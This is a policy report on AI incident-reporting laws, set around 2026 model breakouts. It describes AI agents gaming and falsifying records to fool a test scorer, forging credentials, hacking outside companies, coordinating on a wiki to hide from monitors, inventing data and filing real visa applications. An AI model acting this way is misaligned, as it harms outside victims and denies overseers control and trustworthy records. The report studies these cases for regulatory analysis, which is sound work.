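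Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. According to Willison, it did not yet know which model had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal network led its staff to start shutting down the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, compared findings with Hugging Face and concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

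### California's ruling and the question of deception

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, gave the state's position at a legislative hearing on 10 August, saying that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53 (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Snow stressed that the state had learned of the breach through voluntary public disclosure, not through any reporting duty.

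For three of the four alternatives in SB 53, this seems right. Nobody appears to have stolen or altered the weights of OpenAI's models, and that alternative requires a death or injury anyway. Loss of control also requires a death or injury. John Lindsay, who spoke for OpenAI at the hearing, would not say whether the breach legally counted as loss of control while the company was still investigating, but the answer makes no difference without a death or injury. The agents' conduct matches part of the definition of catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion.

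The remaining alternative, a model that deceives its own developer, requires no harm. Officials seem to have paid it little attention. When Snow discussed the threshold with Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California State Assembly's privacy committee, Bauer-Kahan listed the thresholds for computing and money, 50 people killed or injured, and $1 billion in damage. Neither mentioned deception. The Assembly's background paper for the hearing also describes the duty as covering only death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion.

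The deception alternative exempts an evaluation only if it was designed to elicit the behaviour in question, which here means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking of practice targets. Some news coverage was therefore too quick to dismiss the alternative because the breach happened during a test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for example, reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

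OpenAI could reply that a test of hacking also invites deception, because deception is an ordinary part of hacking. But the test invited the agents to defeat a practice target's security, not OpenAI's, and OpenAI calls their actions unintended. The exception would not cover the agents' conduct in May either, at least where it took place in training runs, because training is not an evaluation.

There is good evidence that the agents used deception. METR found that they extensively researched how to falsify, edit or delete the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. The agents wrongly believed that the test's automated scorer would read these records and fail them for cheating.

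OpenAI could therefore argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not to subvert the company's monitoring. But the scorer belonged to OpenAI, and a false record could also mislead any employee who used it to check what an agent had done. The agents also used forged credentials to gain administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. That is a clearer case of subverting a control, although a court would have to decide whether tricking a company's software counts as deceiving the company.

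The hardest condition to meet is that the manner of the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI gave a reason to think this condition was met when it called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. But the condition concerns the manner of the deception, not the breach as a whole. A few false entries made in a record to pass a test are weak evidence that 50 people might die, while forged credentials that helped hundreds of agents keep working outside their developer's control are better evidence.

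The state's conclusion is defensible, but it depends on this last condition, and the state has not publicly explained it that way. METR published its findings about falsified records on 26 August, 16 days after Snow spoke, which would have been a good reason to look again. In September a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the act is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is true, but it does not address whether the agents deceived OpenAI.

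### OpenAI's notice to the AI Office

OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the breach, according to GovAI, though this does not prove that it was required to. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

A similar breach might escape the duty to report if it involved only an unreleased model, because Article 55 arguably covers only models that are already on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, and although its agents played a small part in the attack, one of them ran code on a Hugging Face server and another copied private data into a public dataset. If the unreleased research model had acted alone, Hugging Face would have suffered nearly the same attack, but OpenAI could have argued that the duty did not apply to that model, unless it came from the same pre-training run as a model on sale.

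The simplest argument that OpenAI owed a report is based on the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed and which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. It is hard to argue that an attack on another company's servers doesn't qualify. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July, although the Commission could not have enforced the duty until 2 August.

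The contrary argument is that the Act itself requires one of the four harms in Article 3(49), and none of them clearly occurred. Nobody died or fell ill. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but the attack caused no known irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. The agents copied code and data. This is serious for the owner, but the originals still work, so the copying does not fit the Commission's draft test for damage to property well.

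A breach of fundamental-rights obligations is the most plausible of the four. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. If the datasets contained personal data, the access may have infringed EU data protection law. But the Commission's draft guidance would count only a large-scale infringement, and the agents were mainly looking for material about their test.

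Hennis makes a similar argument about OpenAI's report on the German wiki. It is weaker here, because breaking into a working company's servers does far more harm than filling a dormant website with messages. Even so, those who say the Act required no report seem to have the stronger case on harm, though the Code probably did require one. The AI Office received a notice about this breach, but a developer that had not signed the Code could have read the same law and not reported it.

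### New York's two texts and SB 1047

New York's RAISE Act did not require a report, because it does not take effect until January 2027. The same breach after that date would have the same result as in California, with the same doubt about deception. The developer would have only 72 hours to resolve that doubt.

The text that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 fits the breach much better. It covered a frontier model autonomously doing something no user had asked for and the critical failure of a technical control, both of which happened in the breach. The only dispute would have been whether the breach was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and OpenAI would have struggled to deny that it was after 700 agents had attacked another company together.

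Under that text, a report might have been due even before the attack. On 5 July OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. If this discovery had started a 72-hour deadline, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

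OpenAI might well not have filed a report. At that stage the agents were not known to have harmed any outsider, and the company could have called the event an ordinary security problem in a research network. OpenAI also says that its incident response leaders were unaware of the significance of the agents' message board. But under a duty to report, someone would have had to consider whether the agents' behaviour had made a disaster more likely, and OpenAI might then have paused for longer than the two days it did.

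Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the vetoed bill, would have covered the breach because it had several possible triggers. His claim is plausible as far as reporting is concerned, because SB 1047 had triggers much like those in New York's June text and also required only a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed that it had to report the breach, since most of the harms SB 1047 counted as critical were far larger.

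The practical benefit is less clear. If the deadline ran from 20 July, SB 1047 would have required a report by 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. The state would have learned earlier only if OpenAI had treated the events of May, June or early July as reportable. Wiener's allies therefore emphasise other parts of the bill. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill could have led to mandatory audits and an obligation to guard against this kind of loss of control. Auditors might have noticed that OpenAI's teams were not passing warnings to one another, but only if they had looked in the right place at the right time.

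Wiener has an interest in the comparison because he campaigned for SB 1047 and then ran for Congress partly on AI safety. In July, he had told KQED that the narrower SB 53 was still a strong law. Newsom's office responded to the criticism by saying that the governor had signed SB 53 and that the law is designed to allow updates as threats change.

### What early reports would have contained

OpenAI's public statements and later technical report make it possible to reconstruct what the company could have told an authority at each deadline. The deadlines in the table run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents.

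| Report due | What OpenAI could have reported | What was missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After 24 hours, 21 July | Its models had broken into Hugging Face during a hacking test with reduced safeguards, using stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws | OpenAI called the research model "pre-release", though it never planned to release it, and believed that the agents were after the answers to the test |
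| After 72 hours, 23 July | Staff had reported that all work with that family of research models had stopped | Staff found another version of the model, which they shut down on 29 July |
| After 15 days, 4 August | The agents had also used four accounts on four other online services, and a few more accounts during other tests | The outside investigators did not yet have the fuller set of agents' records, which OpenAI provided in mid-August |

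The 24-hour report would already have been useful as a warning. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) could say which company its models had attacked, roughly how, and that another of its products was involved. An authority could have used this to ask other AI developers to check their own tests. A report delayed until 4 August would have included other victims but added little that an authority needed to act.

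The mistakes in the early account matter more for learning from the breach. OpenAI first thought that the agents were trying to steal the answers. METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that they already had a way to work out the answers before they attacked Hugging Face. This difference bears on whether the breach involved deception under SB 53. A company that decided within 15 days that its agents had only been stealing answers might have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to report.

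SB 53 allows but does not require a developer to amend its report, so an authority might never have received the corrected account. An SB 53 report would also have been much shorter than OpenAI's public statements, since the act requires only four brief items. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than what the state would receive under SB 53. That is a fair assessment of this breach, but Hugging Face had already gone public and was looking for its attacker. A developer whose victim had noticed nothing would have been under much less pressure to disclose.

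None of these deadlines would have made OpenAI report the attack while it was under way, because OpenAI did not know about it. The first useful warning came from the victim, which had no duty under any of these AI laws to tell OpenAI or an AI regulator.

### What the outside investigation left out

METR and Redwood Research established far more about the agents' behaviour than a four-item report could. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, with access to the message board and about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning. They showed how the agents divided up work, why agents joined an attack they recognised as outside their task, and how some falsified records. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data.

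The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. These dates left out the first unauthorised messages and internet access in May, and the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own network on 19 July. The agreed scope also excluded how OpenAI had investigated the breach and what it planned to fix. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

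These limits matter for reporting duties because every deadline depends on what a company knew and when. To find out whether OpenAI should have reported something earlier, an investigator would start with the team that noticed the unauthorised internet access in May and the staff who let the test continue on 27 June. The only detailed public account of those decisions comes from OpenAI. Calvin told Mission Local that the outside report was good but hardly dealt with OpenAI's organisational failures.

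OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR says that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI took out nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigators say they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who depend on a company's invitation have a reason to be careful that investigators with legal powers would not have.

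The report has further gaps as evidence of how often agents misbehave. Dividing 1,200 by its "tens of thousands of agents" would suggest that about 1% to 12% of the agents used the message board. That range is too wide to compare one model with another, and OpenAI withheld some quantitative details to protect its intellectual property. The figure would also apply only to a hacking test with safeguards switched off, not to customers' use of the models. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, because nobody could read so many records in six days.

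### Hearings, a subpoena and a lawsuit

At the August hearing, Snow said that since the breach the state had briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53, and that it was still evaluating the thresholds. Asked whether any reports had come in through the state's portal, Snow said only that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and on sharing information. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the act.

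On 4 September, Wiener and the sponsors of New York's and Illinois's laws called for AI companies to negotiate a safety pact with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said the pact was a response to the speed of AI development and would not replace legislation. Members of Congress had demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

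California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had more power to obtain them. He announced a formal investigation in September. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena for information, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* notes reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

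On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, ignored warning signs and failed to monitor its experiments properly. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The company also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

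The lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law. In Xinhua's account, the complaint does not accuse OpenAI of failing to file a report under SB 53. The state wants the court to order the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them, and each pay $2,500 per proven violation. The total would depend on how the court counts violations.

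The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, although it had told the public about only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard of at most about a third of them. The state learned of the rest through an investigation that began only after Hugging Face detected the agents on its servers.

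## Unintended model actions that companies disclosed voluntarily in 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, a series of smaller incidents became public. Most happened while companies were training or testing their models, and there are no reports of injuries. Some of the disclosures were not fully voluntary, because the company confirmed the incident only after outsiders had found it or a journalist had asked about it.

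### Break-ins during tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. The models were running without the safeguards that normally limit hacking.

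Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model did and wrote during a test. The search missed some tests that also had internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff noticed the gap and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic, the review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

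A model cannot break into an outside system without internet access, and fewer than 2% of the 481 million transcripts showed any sign of it. Dividing the four incidents by all the transcripts, which gives a rate of about one in 120 million, would therefore be badly misleading.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It gives the same explanation for a separate case, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found and published on 4 August. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test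 in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

AISI published the number of runs, so this case does have a known failure rate of about 21%. The rate applies only to a hacking test run without safeguards and with internet access, a set-up that AISI no longer uses as standard.

Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but waited a month before telling the government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Mission Local reports that systems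 at Meta also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' live systems.

### Visa applications and a false tip

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed an incident in which a model it was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, Hoefer writes, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the department on 8 October. An official told them that the department had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems.

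The false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July became public at the same time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies.

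Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says that they had "minimal real-world impact". That is reasonable for the link shorteners but more debatable for the tip, since a false lead in a homicide case could waste detectives' time or put suspicion on an innocent person.

### The German wiki and OpenAI's six reports

OpenAI's agents used a German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, starting around May. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the agents added roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) describes how they exchanged advice on cheating in tests, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages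 in June, one agent pointed the others to a backup page.

The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published its findings on 4 September, and Reuters reported on the case the same day. OpenAI confirmed the case a day later. The researchers had noticed that the posts stopped abruptly after people connected to OpenAI visited the site, which suggests that employees already knew. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees' accusation was about executives.

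On 16 September OpenAI published reports on six more cases, all from training runs or unreleased research models (Constantin, 2026, *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). One model, which was supposed to summarise its own work so that it could continue a long task, added unauthorised instructions to 27 of the summaries, including some to disregard its constraints. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Another model, asked about company earnings, searched public code for leaked access keys and used one it found. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up. Other models uploaded data to file-sharing sites so that they could cite it as a source, or passed messages between training runs.

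### None clearly met a mandatory threshold

The table lists these incidents in 11 entries. None of the 11 clearly met the threshold of a mandatory reporting law.

| Incident | Who noticed it | When it became public | Known harm | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter outside systems in three tests | Anthropic | 30 July | Unauthorised access | Arguable in the EU |
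| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters another outside system, January | Anthropic, in August | 9 September, about eight months later | Unauthorised access | Arguable in the EU |
| Claude Mythos 5 goes beyond a UK government test | AISI | 4 August | Effects on real people and organisations | Arguable in the EU |
| Meta's systems enter outside organisations' live systems | Unclear | By early September | Unauthorised access | Arguable in the EU |
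| Gemini hacks three companies in a test | Unclear | After nearly two months | Unauthorised access | Arguable in the EU |
| An OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | OpenAI told the government a month after discovery | Unauthorised access | Arguable in the EU |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki, from about May | The wiki's moderators in June, then apparently OpenAI, then outside researchers | 4 September, about four months after it began | About 17,000 unwanted posts | Probably not |
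| Six cases in OpenAI's training and research | OpenAI | 16 September, up to six months later | Use of a leaked key | Probably not |
| A Claude model files 20 visa applications, May and August | Anthropic, in late September | 9 October, up to five months later | False applications, none processed | Probably not |
| A Claude model sends police a false tip, July | Anthropic, in late September | Early October, over two months later | A false lead | Probably not |
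| Claude models run commands on a server and get around access limits | Anthropic | 9 October | "Minimal", according to Anthropic | Probably not |

In the United States, only California's SB 53 was in force. Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or wiki cases. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no breakout had clearly met the states' definition.

The wiki, in which agents advised one another on how to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, probably came closest to requiring a report under SB 53's rule on deception. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had designed the agents' tests to provoke this. A model that learns in training to hide its mistakes is arguably deceiving its developer too. As with the July breach, the obstacle to requiring a report is the condition that catastrophic risk has increased. Tips on cheating in a test are weak evidence of such an increase,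 although tips on evading monitors are somewhat stronger evidence.

In *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, Hennis (2026) compares the wiki incident with each of the four harms in the EU's AI Act and finds that only property damage could arguably apply. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but that a wiki full of agents' messages is not clearly either. OpenAI still reported the incident to the European Commission.

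As with the July breach, the Code probably calls for a report on the break-ins, but the Act may not. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The AI Office may have to take a position soon, because it judged OpenAI's notice about the July breach insufficient and opened an investigation.

### What the companies decide for themselves

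When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment". Eleven days later, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company will track, investigate and disclose such cases. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI set its own disclosure targets, measured in business days.

OpenAI uses "misalignment" for cases in which an AI system fails to follow human values and safety goals. This definition is much broader than any of the legal ones because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It is also vague, which gives OpenAI a lot of discretion over what to publish. If OpenAI decided that an event was an ordinary software fault or was too minor, outsiders could not know that it had made a decision. Missing a target would not in itself break a reporting law, though a company that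 misled the public about its practices could face a suit like the one California has brought.

Anthropic now publishes separate reports on its models' behaviour, in addition to the documents it releases with each new model and the risk reports it issues every three to six months. Its October report did not name the organisations involved because, Anthropic says, they had asked not to be named and it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but leaving out the names makes the report hard to check. A journalist cannot ask an unnamed agency, for example, whether "minimal" is a fair description. The visa applications were easier to check because a State Department official talked about them.

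Anthropic's conclusion from its search of 481 million transcripts also depends on its own view of what is severe. It announced on 9 September that it had found nothing else as bad as the four break-ins. The false tip was two months old by then, but Anthropic did not discover it until later that month. The announcement and the later discovery are consistent if the tip was less severe, but a reader in early September could easily have thought that Anthropic had found everything important.

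### The federal response of October 2026

The leaders of the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to the disclosure of the visa applications on the same day. They said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. They called this "not optional" and a national security obligation, and said they would not tolerate late notification.

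Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce the demand or penalise companies that ignored it. The statement also does not define an incident, so the demand, taken literally, would cover every wrong answer from a chatbot. The statement calls for openness towards the victims and the public but does not specify which federal office should receive the reports.

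The demand therefore has few features of a legal duty. The task force referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have signed a White House accord on controls and audits. Federal law still does not clearly require companies to report breakouts, but officials can apply pressure in other ways. One of the task force's co-chairs heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers.

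In mid-October the task force asked Emil Michael, another co-chair, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer writes that the agencies also want companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting an agent.

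According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), these practices are also voluntary, but they are the government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which companies test AI. They would cover far more of the incidents in the table than the state laws do. The visa applications look much like what NIST, NSA and CISA call a "control incident", and the false tip fits one of their examples well, unauthorised communication with outsiders. But the agencies leave a common severity scale for future work and advise each company to set its own criteria in the meantime.

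The administration appears not to have published Michael's reporting process as of early December. Anthropic has revised how it evaluates its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Congress has held hearings, and Leiserson (2026), in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, told two House subcommittees that the country needed congressional leadership to deal with cyber incidents involving AI. For now, the practices could gain legal force mainly if New York's new AI office designated them as an equivalent federal standard.

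### Voluntary disclosure or a duty

The best argument for voluntary disclosure is that it covers model actions that the reporting laws don't. Those laws clearly required none of the 11 disclosures in the table. The companies' accounts are also public, while incident reports to California and New York are confidential. The companies' accounts can be more detailed too. SB 53 requires only a short description of an incident, but OpenAI published how many summaries its model had altered and what some of the added instructions said.

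Voluntary disclosure was sometimes fast, but not always. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications within about two weeks of finding them, so a 15-day deadline would have made little difference. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government, and the same deadline would have halved the delay. Google disclosed its incident after nearly two months, when a journalist asked about it. Because no legal deadline applied, the companies with the longest delays faced little more than embarrassment.

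A duty to report incidents would make the most difference at companies that stay silent. The known cases come from four developers. Others may have had no incidents, may not have looked for any, or may have found some and said nothing, and outsiders cannot tell which. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the more durable solution would be to expand current laws so that the public learns of the next incident, whichever company it comes from.

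OpenAI's dealings with Congress support this argument. After the July breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says it refused to answer. New York Assembly member Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules. The contrast is some evidence for such rules, but OpenAI may have filed its report on the wiki only after the story broke.

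There is also no common definition of what to report. OpenAI reports "misalignment", Anthropic "unintended model actions", and the federal agencies "control incidents". Comparing the companies by their number of reports would therefore reflect their choices about what to publish as much as their models' behavior.

Outside reviewers depend on the company for access to its records, as METR did after the July breach. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that the work needed dozens of people with no relationship with the company to protect. Even so, outside review has been useful, because preparing transcripts for METR led Anthropic to find its fourth break-in before METR had reviewed anything.

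On balance, the incidents of 2026 make a good case for a broader reporting duty than those that now exist, which would have covered few or none of them. A lower reporting threshold would also have to come with a duty to search transcripts for incidents, because Anthropic, which searched its own and disclosed what it found, now looks worse than a competitor that has never searched.

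## Deaths linked to chatbot conversations

None of the model actions that companies disclosed in 2026 is known to have injured anyone. When a user dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, the harm is certain, but it is unclear whether the chatbot helped to cause the death and whether a conversation is the kind of event that the reporting laws cover. The company may also not learn of the death for months.

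### The lawsuits and OpenAI's replies

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son. PC Gamer reports that, in their complaint, they also say the chatbot told him his thoughts were valid instead of raising the alarm. In a November court filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that the death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. OpenAI also attributed the harm to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product.

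Both accounts could be true. A chatbot could urge a user to seek help 100 times and still encourage the user at other moments, and it could make things worse for someone already at risk.

Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon, is a plaintiff in a newer case, filed in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. Habib believes ChatGPT convinced his son that a person of his character was going to suffer (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), the organisation that filed the suit, accuses OpenAI of negligence. Most of what the public knows about this case comes from the family's side. In February, OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment on such suits, saying that the first filings often leave out relevant circumstances (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). Many of the suits are now coordinated in a single proceeding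 in California. As of early December, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused a user's death.

On the same day in October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Their main charge is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The alleged harms include assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging delusions. The states filed separately, but their complaints share counsel and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations. Florida had sued in June, alleging that OpenAI concealed serious risks (PBS NewsHour, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks*, 2026).

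OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may date from before August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answer that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

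The states sued under consumer protection law. None of them is among the three states that have passed incident reporting laws for frontier developers, so OpenAI did not have to report such deaths to their attorneys general.

### Loss of control in California and New York

Raine died before any of the AI reporting duties applied. Suppose a user dies in March 2027 after similar conversations with a chatbot that runs on a new frontier model.

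Most of the definition in the California and New York acts does not cover these deaths. Nobody has tampered with the model's weights, the model has not deceived its developer, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Even 100 such deaths might not reach it, because the harm has to come from a single incident and each user's conversations are probably a separate incident. The only part that might apply is loss of control, which neither act defines.

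A family's lawyer could argue that the chatbot encouraged suicide even though its developer had trained it not to, and that someone died. This reading would not make every bad answer reportable, because the definition still requires a death or an injury.

The developer could argue that the model only replied to messages, and that the company could have retrained it or switched it off at any time. The definition also lists loss of control alongside stolen weights and catastrophic risk, which suggests that legislators had in mind models that escape human direction rather than ordinary products that give harmful answers.

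The attorneys general allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in order to build trust. This makes the broad reading harder to defend. If they are right, the chatbot was doing roughly what OpenAI had built it to do, and a product can be dangerous even when its maker has full control of it.

A developer could also dispute the cause, because the definition does not include indirect causes. The case against a duty to report is therefore much stronger, but neither state appears to have ruled on such a death.

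### The EU's two duties

Article 73 would not apply to the death, because a general chatbot is not a high-risk system. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression might count as a high-risk medical device, but its maker would report deaths through the reporting system for medical devices instead. Article 73 will therefore produce few if any reports of suicides linked to chatbots.

Article 55 is more promising because it applies regardless of the product and covers deaths that a failure "indirectly" led to. But there must first be an incident or malfunction. A chatbot's encouragement of self-harm would probably count as one under the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, at least as unexpected behaviour. It is less clear whether merely failing to notice a user's despair would count.

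Under the draft, a human decision between the failure and the harm does not break the causal link. Applying this to a person's decision to end their own life is a further step, which a provider could reasonably contest.

A provider might argue, as OpenAI's defence in the Raine case illustrates, that a user who had been suicidal for years might have died without the chatbot. That could be true in any given case, but it is a stronger argument against paying damages than against reporting the death. Under the Code of Practice, a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, and reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company can therefore report a suspected link and still deny in court that there was one.

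The claim of "unforeseeable use" relates to another limit in the draft, which covers only a system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The claim is weak because OpenAI evidently foresees such conversations. It trains ChatGPT to respond to signs of distress and has published estimates of how many users express suicidal intent.

Article 55 therefore probably covers a death if the record shows that the model encouraged it. This is still an interpretation, because the AI Office appears not to have published a decision on such a case. The Act's definition does not require the death to occur in the EU, but a provider might argue that a death in Lebanon is outside the AI Office's responsibility. The Office could reply that people in Europe use the same model.

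### When the company becomes aware

A company may have a record of the whole conversation from the day it takes place and still not know that the user has died. It sees only that the user has stopped writing, which also happens when users lose interest. It usually learns of the death from a relative, a journalist or a court filing.

In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Duties under the reporting laws depend only on what a company knew after the harm, which is easier to establish than what it should have recognised beforehand but can still be uncertain.

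Suppose the user in the invented case dies on 2 March 2027. On 10 March a local newspaper reports that the user had talked to the chatbot for months. The company receives the family's complaint, which quotes the conversations, on 1 September, and its staff finish reading the full record on 20 September. The table shows when a report would be due, assuming for the two states that the conversations count as a loss of control.

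| Event that makes the company aware | New York, 72 hours | EU Code of Practice, 10 days | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper story, 10 March | 13 March | 20 March | 25 March |
| Family's complaint, 1 September | 4 September | 11 September | 16 September |
| Staff finish reading the record, 20 September | 23 September | 30 September | 5 October |

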